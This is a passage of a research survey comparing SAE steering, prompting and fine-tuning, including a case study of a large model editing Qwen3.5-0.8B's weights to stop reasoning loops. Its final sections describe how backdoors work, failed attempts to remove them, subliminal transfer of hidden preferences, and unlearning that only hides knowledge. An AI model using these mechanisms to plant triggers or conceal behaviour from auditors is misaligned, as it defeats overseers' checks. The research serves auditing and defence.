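Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, find the features for a language using only about 100 sentences in it. They keep the SAE features active in every sentence, then discard those also active in every one of 100 sequences of random tokens. The discarded features respond to things like punctuation rather than to the language. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than five features per language remained. Projecting out the top two at a given layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected the others, so suppression had few side effects, at least on the measure they used. The exception was English, where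 removing the features did almost nothing.

To test amplification, Wong and colleagues asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, and added a steering vector for one of twelve languages. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. In a second task, the models read an English passage and had to answer questions about it in another language. These answers were scored with F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. For the prompting rows, the prompt named the language.

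| | Translation, Gemma 3 1B | Translation, Gemma 3 4B | Answers, Gemma 3 1B | Answers, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 12.7 | 14.6 |
| Difference in means | 15.3 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 21.7 |
| *LangFIR* | 15.5 | 26.6 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Prompting | 22.2 | 35.5 | 12.3 | 7.9 |

On translation, both steering methods work far better than no steering but clearly worse than naming the language in the prompt. On questions about an English passage, steering works better than prompting. Prompting alone almost always produced English answers, presumably because the long passage outweighed a few words of instruction. The steering vector acts on each token, however long the passage is.

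*LangFIR* improves only slightly on difference in means, and it does worse in one of the four comparisons. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need the same sentences translated into several languages.

Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, found the same reversal with three models from two families. On translation, SAE steering produced the right language 92% of the time on average, slightly less often than prompting, and the translations were slightly worse. On multilingual question answering, it controlled the language better than prompting. Combining steering with prompting gave the best language control and the best answers, so steering does not have to reduce accuracy when the prompt asks for the same language.

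Neither group fine-tuned a model to answer in a given language. That baseline would be hard to beat, because full fine-tuning on a few thousand passages with German answers should teach the model to answer in German regardless of the passage's language.

### Sentiment, stance and politeness

*From Black Box to Controller* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE steering with full fine-tuning. Its method, NeuroSteer, selects SAE features by the difference in how often they are active, one of the statistics Liu and colleagues compared. It then steers with a weighted sum of those features. Most of the experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 0.1 billion parameters, and steer at layer 6 of 12.

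The table gives the share of continuations that had the wanted property, as judged by a language model. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so a higher value usually means less fluent text.

| GPT-2 small | Original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | NeuroSteer, strength 0.1 | NeuroSteer, strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From agreeing to disagreeing (%) | 23.0 | 26.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 66.0 |
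| From disagreeing to agreeing (%) | 39.0 | 53.0 | 76.0 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
| Perplexity, stance | – | 5.6 | 3.8 | 10.3 | 13.0 |
| From polite to impolite (%) | 4.8 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 23.4 | 52.4 |
| From impolite to polite (%) | 5.0 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 26.6 |
| Perplexity, politeness | – | 8.3 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 34.8 |

At the higher strength, steering beat full fine-tuning in three of the four directions. But its text was less fluent, so it is better to compare the methods at similar fluency. On politeness, steering at a strength of 0.1 had about the same perplexity as full fine-tuning, and was almost three times as good at making the model rude but about half as good at making it polite. On stance, full fine-tuning beat steering at 0.1 in both directions and had lower perplexity.

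Two results suggest that the fine-tuning was poor. A model fine-tuned on the polite texts in a training set of about 8,000 should write politely more than 19% of the time. The perplexity of 3.8 is also suspiciously low, given that the original model's ordinary text has a perplexity of 25 to 29 in the paper's other experiments. The fine-tuned model may well be repeating sentences from the stance dataset, which has only 972. Chen and colleagues varied the steering strength but report no comparable range of learning rates or training lengths for fine-tuning.

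The sentiment experiments have no full fine-tuning baseline, but they clearly show the side effects of stronger interventions. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 negative openings, and the original model continued none of them positively.

| Strength | Positive continuations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| 0.1 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| 0.6 | 98.4 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 | 99.0 | 85.8 |
| 2.1 | 99.2 | 125.8 |

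Nearly all the benefit is reached at a steering strength of 0.6. Raising the strength to 2.1 adds less than one percentage point and almost quadruples the perplexity. A paper that reported only the highest score would make steering look slightly more effective but much more harmful than it is at 0.6. On Gemma-2-2B, a strength of 0.7 raised positive continuations from 41% to 74% with no increase in perplexity.

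Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text, though. In the experiment on toxic language, steering cut GPT-2's perplexity from 25.5 to 11.6, probably because the text became blander, not because a push toward politeness made the model a much better writer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't establish accuracy or coherence, and they didn't test whether steering affected any unrelated abilities, of which GPT-2 small has few.

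### Predicting side effects in advance

Testing every candidate feature on many tasks takes a lot of compute. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would steer with few side effects, using properties computed without steering.

Duan measures a feature's stability and its collateral spread. Stability measures how consistently the feature changes the next-token scores across different texts. If Δᵢ is the change in scores on text i and Δ̄ is the average change, stability is the average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|, which is 1 if the changes for all texts lie along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of SAE features in a later layer that shift by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the original feature's effect on the scores.

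The predictors include how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, how often the features are active together, and how strongly the feature's direction promotes particular words. A simple linear model was trained to predict stability and spread from these, using 300 features from each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and, for comparison, Llama-3.1-8B.

The predictions beat simple baselines, such as how often the feature is active, in all four models. They were weakest for Gemma-2-2B, the model used in most of the steering experiments above. Duan then ranked unseen features by how cleanly they were predicted to steer and tested the top and bottom groups on new texts.

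| | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Spread, predicted clean | Spread, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |

In GPT-2, the features that Duan expected to be clean did better on both stability and spread. In Pythia, only the difference in stability was statistically significant. In Gemma, these features were, if anything, less stable, and their spread was only 4% lower. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a rule found in GPT-2 must be tested again before it is applied to a newer model.

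Another reason not to rely on these predictions yet is that Duan added each direction only at the last token, at a strength of 1. Cho and colleagues used strengths of up to 36 for MMLU and 62 for HarmBench in Gemma-2-2B, and Xie started at 600. The later layers respond almost linearly to a small push, and Duan's predictors make sense under that assumption. The pushes that caused damage in the other experiments were far too large for the assumption to hold. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread had already faded at a strength of 2.

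Collateral spread has also not yet been shown to predict harm that a user would notice. Changing a feature could shift hundreds of others slightly without affecting any answer, or shift only three and make the model much worse at arithmetic.

### How to measure side effects

For now, researchers have to steer the model and test it. A basic control is to add random directions of the same length at the same layers and tokens. If these also improve the score, the gain can't be attributed to the chosen feature. When Cho and colleagues replaced their selected features with random ones, MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%, or to 28.7% when the model could only answer with a valid letter. This shows that the selection matters, but a control that reduces the model to guessing is easy to beat. Repeating the control at steering strengths that don't break the model would be more informative.

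The choice of other tasks matters at least as much. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish preserving fluency and unrelated abilities from preserving behaviour closely related to the target. The related behaviour is easier to damage and to overlook. For a refusal feature, it is answering harmless questions that sound alarming, which is where Gemma's losses appeared. At least one of the unrelated tasks should require a long answer, since MMLU scores hardly changed despite the collapse at double strength.

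*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares how steering meant to reduce social stereotypes affects pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in the pretrained models. In the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the aggregate scores did not show this.

It is therefore better to count the answers that a method repairs and spoils on each task. These counts also allow a quick check of whether a change is real. If a method has no true effect on accuracy, each changed answer is equally likely to be repaired or spoiled, and the net gain has a standard deviation of about √N, where N is the number of changed answers. On MMLU-Pro, steering one feature per layer repaired 54 answers and spoiled 39. The net gain of 15 is only 1.6 times √93, so it could easily be chance. On MMLU, fine-tuning changed 2,724 answers for a net gain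 of 508, which is almost ten times √2,724.

Researchers need to test both methods at several strengths to compare them at equal levels of damage. For fine-tuning, this means saving copies of the model during training or scaling the change in its weights, as Xu and colleagues did.

Finally, researchers should test the prompted, fine-tuned and steered models on the same questions, and fine-tune on the same examples they used to choose the features. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned on the same examples but did not try a prompt. Xie and Wong and colleagues tried prompts but did not fine-tune. For MMLU, the missing prompt baseline would have taken almost no effort, since the obvious prompt to try is "Answer with a single letter."

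## A case study: the reasoning loops of Qwen3.5-0.8B

In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B rarely reaches an answer. It writes something like "Wait, let me reconsider", then repeats the same few lines until the software cuts it off. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, 93.0% of its responses hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

In November 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave Qwen3.5-0.8B to GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model made by OpenAI, and asked it to improve the small model's mathematics without using gradients. Astra could analyse and edit the weights in Python and had 50 forward passes, each of which ran the small model on a batch of practice problems or other texts. As Wang, Hsu and colleagues point out, the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem, but it included no instructions for fixing it.

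Astra's edit raised the MATH-500 score sixfold. Within weeks, other researchers had reproduced it, analysed its components and found several ways to get a similar result with fewer resources. They could do this because Takehi and colleagues had released complete logs. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) credits them for the logs, then separates their stronger claims from their weaker ones.

### Reversing the loop direction

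Astra began by writing four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained productive reasoning, and the other contained a looping version of the same reasoning. According to Barry's reconstruction from the logs, Astra then ran all eight texts through the model, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. The result, scaled to length one, is the loop direction u. This method is called difference in means, and it took 15 minutes.

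Astra then edited the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19, counting from 0, by changing each chosen column wⱼ to

wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

This multiplies the neuron's component along u by 1 − α. A strength of 1 therefore removes the component, and a strength of 6 reverses it and makes it five times as large, so a neuron that pushed toward looping now pushes away from it. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the column is (1, 1, 1), the component is 1.4 before the edit, 0 at a strength of 1, and −7 at a strength of 6.

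Astra tried several versions on practice problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Random direction | 12.5 |
| All columns, strength 1 | 33 |
| All columns, strength 2 | 43 |
| All columns, strength 3 | 48 |
| 64 columns per layer, strength 6 | 55 |

The most important control here, the random direction, had almost no effect. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports an average batch size of 64 problems, which would give each figure a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

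Reversing the component probably works better than removing it because the edit changes only two layers, and whatever the other layers write along u stays in the stream. Reversing the component in those two layers can cancel some of that. Syed's measurements fit this explanation. On looping text, the cosine similarity between the stream and u at layer 15 was 0.214 in the original model and 0.065 in the edited one, so even at a strength of 6 the stream as a whole still pointed slightly toward looping.

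The final version edits the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text. That makes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours.

### The results, and how repeatable they are

Takehi and colleagues tested the edit on MATH-500, GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. They also ran Astra again from scratch with smaller budgets. All figures are percentages.

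| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Answers at the token limit (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| Edit found with 10 passes | 12.3 | 25.7 | 49.0 | 87.2 |
| Edit found with 25 passes | 14.1 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 86.4 |
| Edit found with 50 passes | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

The model loops on all kinds of requests, and it fails any test in which it never reaches an answer. Fewer loops can therefore explain the gain on IFEval, even though Astra had practised only on mathematics.

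Maier's main complaint about these numbers is that they come from one run per budget. IFEval fell by 9 points between 10 and 25 passes, so nobody could tell how much of the final result was luck. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*. They had Astra search three times for an edit that would improve the same model at mathematics, with 50 requests per search, and the gains on MATH-500 were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The best edit changed 1,023 weights in a single column, while the worst changed more than a million.

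All three edits were in layer 23, the last layer, and none of these matched the first edit's gain of 40 points. This kind of search can evidently find a good repair, but one run in three found very little.

### Reading weights, or steering?

Takehi and colleagues call what Astra did weight-space programming. They present it, along with experiments on much smaller networks, as evidence that large language models can natively read and write other models' weights. They predict that weights "will soon be natively optimized by LLMs".

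Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected the next day that this conflates two different things. In three of the experiments, Astra worked without tools from raw numbers in its prompt, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on many batches of problems, as a human engineer would. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, relays a similar argument from Sean Goedecke. Maier accepts the Qwen result as real and well measured, but notes that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with easier ways to stop loops, such as other sampling settings or a standard ablation of one direction.

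Wang, Hsu and colleagues extend their argument that the edit is a form of steering. Like any rank-1 edit, it adds (v·h)u to the stream, where h is the list of neuron activations. They call v the sensing vector, and it determines how much of u is added at each token. In Astra's edit, vⱼ is −α(u·wⱼ) for the edited columns and 0 for the rest, but v can take other values. When Wang, Hsu and colleagues kept u and trained v, the edit worked better.

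This argument is decisive for the Qwen edit, because the edit's direction comes from averaging activations and its strength from trial and error, and neither step involves reading what individual weights mean. Astra's contribution was good research judgement: it diagnosed the fault, wrote clean contrasting texts and ran a random control.

The edit's effect also depends only modestly on context. Syed found that, before the edit, the 64 neurons in each layer wrote only 40 to 56% more along u on looping text than on text that finishes. The edit therefore pushes the model away from u nearly all the time, and somewhat harder when it loops. A constant push should then work almost as well, and Barry reports that a plain steering vector has the same effect. The weight edit still has the practical advantage of running in unmodified software.

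### Choosing the strengths with a linear program

Barry noticed that Astra had spent most of its time on a problem with a standard solution. With u fixed, the push at token t is v·hₜ, which is linear in v. A good v should make this push large on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones, and both requirements are linear inequalities in v.

To get the tokens, Barry took the model's own answers and labelled some tokens as looping (deep inside a loop) and others as productive (well before any loop starts). The linear program then finds the v that minimises

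|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to

v·hₜ ≤ −δ on looping tokens, and |v·hₜ| ≤ ε on productive tokens

where δ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping and ε the largest tolerable disturbance elsewhere. In practice no v meets every condition, so the program allows violations at a price.

Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries to exactly zero, so the program also selects the columns. Suppose there are two neurons, with activations (2, 1) on a looping token and (0, 1) on a productive one, and let δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The vector (−0.5, 0) pushes by −1 on the looping token and 0 on the productive one, and its absolute values sum to 0.5. The vector (−0.45, −0.1), which uses both neurons, also satisfies the conditions, but its absolute values sum to 0.55. The program therefore sets the second neuron's entry to zero, which is sensible because that neuron is equally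 active on both tokens.

Barry kept the eight most effective columns in each layer and solved again for their values. Each solution took about a minute. He tested the edits on problems he had not used for fitting or tuning.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
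| Linear program, direction from the model's own output | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

(Astra's edit has slightly fewer changed weights here than above because some changes vanish in rounding.) The linear program changes an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit, yet matches it on mathematics and comes within about two points of it on IFEval. It needs labelled tokens from real loops, so it fits v to data, much like training a sensing vector, but without a backward pass through the model.

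### Synthetic texts or the model's own output

Barry derived a direction from Qwen's real output using a simple repetition detector and no language model. The last row of the table shows that this direction produced 91% of the gain on MATH-500, 92% on GSM8K and slightly more than the full gain on IFEval, although Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that synthetic texts give a substantially better direction than real output.

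The same source is better for mathematics in both findings, but the size of its advantage differs. One likely reason is that the findings rely on different contrasts. Comparing answers that loop with answers that finish also compares hard problems with easy ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the Anthropic model that Kundu used to repeat Astra's experiment, considered such a direction and rejected it for this reason. Barry's productive tokens come from before a loop starts, which should remove much of the difference in difficulty.

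Another possible reason is that the linear program can make up for a poor direction. In Astra's recipe, u determines both where the push goes and how strong it is at each token, so an error in u makes both worse. Barry fits the strengths separately, to real loops. Using Barry's direction in Astra's column formula would show which explanation is right.

### Simpler repairs

Qwen3.5-0.8B has thinking mode off by default. It hardly loops in this mode, and Syed measured 41.0% on MATH-500 for the unedited model. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run that got 44 to 52% at the full token limit. Leaving thinking mode off thus gives most or all of the MATH-500 gain without the edit. The edit looks better on GSM8K, where the unedited model scores 55.5% with thinking off and the edited one 67.1% with thinking on, though the sampling settings differ.

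Those settings matter a good deal. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite an analysis by Pyke in which the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. Takehi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens and therefore repetition. In Kundu's tests, the unedited model scored 19.6% on MATH-500 at a temperature of 1.0 but only 7.8% at 0.6.

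In Kundu's own experiment, Claude worked under much the same rules as Astra and reached 51.4% on MATH-500 with 10 passes, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. It scaled down the final normalisation, which multiplies every token's score by the same constant. It also made "Wait" less likely and the end-of-thinking marker more likely, but never used a loop direction.

The scaling amounts to a change of sampling settings. The software subtracts a presence penalty p from the score z of any token that has already appeared, then divides by the temperature T. With scaled scores this gives

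(sz − p)/T = (z − p/s)/(T/s)

so with T = 0.6, p = 1.5 and s = 0.68, the edited model behaves like the original at a temperature of 0.88 and a penalty of 2.21. Kundu tested this part of the 50-pass edit separately.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | At the token limit | Repeating itself at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 93.3 | 89.7 |
| Scaling only | 20.9 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 79.0 | 54.4 |
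| Scaling and token edits | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 32.7 | 7.1 |

Nearly all of the gain on IFEval came from the sampling change. Different settings alone bring the unedited model to 52%, so Astra's IFEval result is much weaker evidence of general improvement. On MATH-500, the scaling accounts for 28% of the gain, and changes to a handful of words account for the rest. Sampling software can usually raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens directly, so a similar repair may be possible without editing any weights.

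The last column also shows that stopping the loops did not always let the model finish its answer. After Claude's edit, only 7.1% of answers ended in repetition, but almost a third still ran out of tokens while reasoning at length.

None of these studies tried a repetition penalty, which scales down the scores of tokens already used. Kundu left it at its neutral value of 1.0, as did Takehi and colleagues. Both used a presence penalty of 1.5 throughout, but the original model still looped.

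### The limit: a model that rarely loops

Takehi and colleagues ran the same experiment on Gemma 3 270M, which reaches its token limit on only 8.5% of MATH-500 problems. The model scored 6.8% before editing, and 7.0, 7.6, 7.7 and 7.0% after searches with 5, 10, 25 and 50 passes. When Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude, the score fell from 9.2% to 8.3%, which could be chance. Takehi and colleagues conclude that editing can remove an obstacle to an ability the model has, but can't add an ability it lacks.

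Gemma alone is weak support for so general a conclusion. It has a third as many parameters as the Qwen model and is poor at mathematics, so there may have been little for any method to improve. A better control is Qwen3.5-0.8B itself with thinking off, where it doesn't loop but still fails more than half the problems. Syed found that Astra's edit took the score there from 41.0% to 37.2%. The drop may be chance, but there is certainly no sign of better mathematics. (The edit did little harm elsewhere with thinking off: GSM8K rose by 1.8 points and HumanEval, a programming test, by 2.5.)

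Hu and colleagues report a similar case from scientific programming. The small model solved none of the SciCode test problems before or after an edit that Astra made specifically for that benchmark.

### Comparison with training

None of these studies fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, although it would have been feasible: the weights, gradients and optimizer need about 13 GB, and Syed used an 80 GB processor. Syed did train a rank-16 LoRA and a series of sparse edits, in which gradient descent can change only a chosen set of weights.

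To make the training data, Syed had the model answer MATH training problems with thinking off, kept the correct answers, and rewrote them in the thinking format, with the reasoning, the end marker and a final answer. For the sparse edits, Syed then trained the weights with the largest gradients. These are the scores on MATH-500 with thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
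| Original model | 15.4 |
| Astra's edit | 18.9 |
| 140 weights with the largest gradients | 39.0 |
| 1,398 weights with the largest gradients | 42.9 |
| 1,398 weights at random | 16.3 |
| 139,750 weights with the largest gradients | 45.5 |
| 139,750 weights at random | 43.4 |
| LoRA | 41.0 |
| Original model, thinking off | 41.0 |

Training took two to nine minutes, and 50 examples worked nearly as well as 7,111. Even randomly placed weights worked when the edit was about the size of Astra's, so changing only 0.016% of a model is not evidence of special insight into it.

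The training data probably limited the scores. The examples teach the model to write the short answers it gives with thinking off inside the thinking block, and every successful method ended up close to the thinking-off score. LoRA doing no better than 1,398 weights is therefore weak evidence that full fine-tuning would not have helped. A fair test of full fine-tuning would train on long solutions that finish.

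Astra's edit does badly in this table because it needs a higher token limit. Syed also ran the edits with the original limit and sampling settings, counting only answers that were finished and correct.

| | Within 4,096 tokens | Within 32,768 tokens | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 6.7 | 52.1 | 21,966 |
| Trained edit, 1,398 weights | 39.5 | 45.7 | 6,861 |
| Astra's edit plus the 139,750-weight edit at half strength | – | 62.2 | 11,523 |

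The trained edit makes the model stop early, while the steering edit lets it think for longer, which gives better results when the token budget is large enough. Combining them works much better than using either alone. Syed chose half strength from three values by testing on MATH-500 itself, so the 62.2% score is slightly inflated, but quarter strength also reached 59.8%.

The two edits also differ in their side effects. With thinking on, the original model finished its reasoning on 61 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Astra's edit raised this to 105, while the 139,750-weight edit, trained only on mathematics, lowered it to 36. A direction for looping in general seems to carry over to code better than training on finished mathematical answers does. But training can target loops more directly. Syed cites a method from the company Liquid AI that trains a model against the first token of a loop.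 This method cut looping in the larger Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% of answers to 1%.

The nearest comparison with full fine-tuning uses an older model and much simpler tasks. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), four frontier models edited Qwen2.5-0.5B without gradients, using 16 examples of each task, such as turning a word into its opposite. Averaged over six tasks, full fine-tuning on the same examples scored 86.5% and LoRA 87.9%. The models edited by the four frontier models scored between 80.5% and 92.6%, with unfinished runs counted as they stood.

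The editors had an advantage because they could draw on prior knowledge of antonyms and wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas restricted Astra to the 16 examples, it scored 81.0%, below full fine-tuning. The edits also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Most often they added a fixed direction whenever the model detected the prompt's format. When the same request was phrased as a question and answer, one editor's accuracy fell to 13%, compared with 48% for a rank-1 edit trained by gradient descent on the same examples.

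## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

If a fine-tuned model and its original process the same text, one set of activations can be subtracted from the other. At token t the difference is

δₜ = hₜ(fine-tuned) − hₜ(original)

This is the shift that Adila and colleagues call the oracle, because adding it to the original's activations reproduces the fine-tuned model. It splits into an average and a remainder:

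δₜ = δ̄ + (δₜ − δ̄)

The average δ̄ is an ordinary steering vector, and the remainder depends on the text. If δ̄ accounts for most of the change in the model's behavior, fine-tuning was an indirect way to find a steering vector, but no constant vector can replace it if the remainder accounts for most of the change.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the average shift in the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and just over half were versions of Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Most of these small models had learned false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes, from synthetic documents.

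Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 texts from an ordinary pretraining dataset. They recorded the residual stream at the middle layer and averaged the difference between the two models separately for each of the first five tokens. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and five tokens are too few to establish much of a topic, so any meaning in the average must come from the fine-tuning.

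Patchscope is a method for finding out what the vectors mean. It uses a prompt in which a few words are each repeated after an arrow, inserts the vector at the last token, and records which word the model produces next. At the most revealing position, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic.

They also had the fine-tuned model answer 20 ordinary requests while they added the vector to every token, at the highest strength that kept the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the Gemma model trained on cake documents began with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice responded to the same request by recommending high-growth stocks.

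These readings are informative enough to identify what a model was trained for. A GPT-5 agent that had the readings and could ask the models five questions worked out the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had no readings but could ask 50 questions.

However, Minder and colleagues steered the fine-tuned model, not the original, so they amplified a shift that fine-tuning had already produced. Their results show that this shift encodes the topic of the fine-tuning data, but not that adding the vector to the original model would make it give the oven temperature stated in the false documents.

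### How much of the training the shift explains

A second experiment tested whether the shift matters to the fine-tuned model. Let u be the unit vector along δ̄. At every token, the software replaced the fine-tuned model's strength along u with the original model's:

h′ = h + (u·h_original − u·h)u

This is clamping, with a target that the original model supplies.

In all three small models, the replacement made the fine-tuning documents harder to predict, so the shift had been helping the models predict them. On ordinary text, the replacement improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions. It made Gemma's slightly worse, but replacing an unrelated direction had about the same effect. Minder and colleagues conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning document is about cakes, so a constant shift toward cakes lowers the loss on all of them, and the training data contains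 no other text on which it would raise the loss.

If so, adding other text to the training data should weaken the shift. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in different amounts of ordinary text.

| Ordinary texts added | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | Much weaker, and already at the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 40,000 | The agent no longer scores above the grade for naming the core topic, on average |
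| 80,000 | Steering has almost no effect beyond the baseline in any of the three models |

In Llama 3.2 1B, the false facts faded along with the trace, but in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 1B they faded considerably less. If the constant shift had stored the facts, weakening it should have weakened them about equally. Much of what the documents taught those two models therefore seems to be in the rest of the change, which depends on the text.

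The trace is also specific to narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat model, and a partial trace after training on a moderately wide domain. The agent identified the narrow topic equally well when they compared the narrowly fine-tuned chat models with their base versions, a difference that includes all of the chat training. Training on documents about a single topic can therefore dominate the average shift even after much more varied training, so these models are not typical of full fine-tuning.

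### When one vector replaces the training

A stricter test is to discard the fine-tuned weights and keep only a vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for cases in which a fine-tuned model acts on consequences that its training examples never state. They found that in many of these cases LoRA had essentially added a constant steering vector toward a general concept, which affected every task related to that concept. Steering vectors they trained from scratch produced the same broad generalisation.

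One of the tasks was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. A steering vector can produce this behaviour even though it is added to every prompt, because the model is already sensitive to the trigger. For example, suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(t + s − 2), where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and s is the steering vector's contribution. Without steering, the neuron outputs 0 whether or not the trigger is present. With s = 1.5, it outputs 0.5 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise.

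Removing a backdoor with a vector can still be hard. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from a handful of general questions worked no better than random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone checking a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. These failures show that the right direction is hard to find without knowing what the training taught, but they are weaker evidence that no such direction exists.

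*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where fine-tuning passes on a preference that the training data never mention. A "teacher" model with the instruction "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers. Fine-tuning a copy of the original model, the "student", on those numbers can make it prefer cats too.

Blank and colleagues compared the average change that the instruction caused in the teacher's residual stream (the teacher's vector) with the average change that fine-tuning caused in the student's (the student's vector). The two vectors became closely aligned as training went on. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour cats, and replacing the student's component along that vector with the original model's removed over half of the preference. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while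 the teacher wrote the numbers, the preference hardly passed to the student.

Steering the original Qwen2.5-7B with the teacher's vector predicted which animal preferences would transfer to a student. Of the 16 preferences tested, those that steering could produce were generally the ones that separately trained students acquired (a correlation of 0.75), and the four for which steering had no effect did not transfer at all.

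These results are for LoRA. In three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, full fine-tuning on the same kind of data did not raise the preference above the original model's. When the teacher was steered directly with a vector, a fully fine-tuned student could still learn the vector, but more weakly and less consistently than with LoRA. The effect was also much weaker in Gemma-3-4B, the only small model Blank and colleagues tested, than in Qwen2.5-7B.

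This may be because LoRA has few ways to lower the loss. A rank-8 correction can change each matrix's output along only eight directions, so pushing consistently in one direction is a good use of that limited capacity. Full fine-tuning can fit the same data with many small, separate changes. The evidence that fine-tuning amounts to steering is much stronger for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and studies of LoRA alone can't show whether it holds for full fine-tuning.

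### Neurons and attention heads that training reuses

In the second part of their project, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. They studied models with trained-in backdoors, models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had acquired preferences from unrelated data. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, and they built auditing methods that identify the trained behaviour from the weights.

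This helps explain why fine-tuning resembles steering. If a neuron already adds "cat" to the stream, training can make the model prefer cats by making that neuron active more often, without creating a new direction. The result would be close to steering with the neuron's output vector, except that the amount added would still depend on the text.

Their comparison also suggests that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide knowledge instead of removing it. Anthropic similarly reports that a small amount of fine-tuning restored what one such method had suppressed. So changing a model's weights does not necessarily remove knowledge any more than suppressing a feature does.

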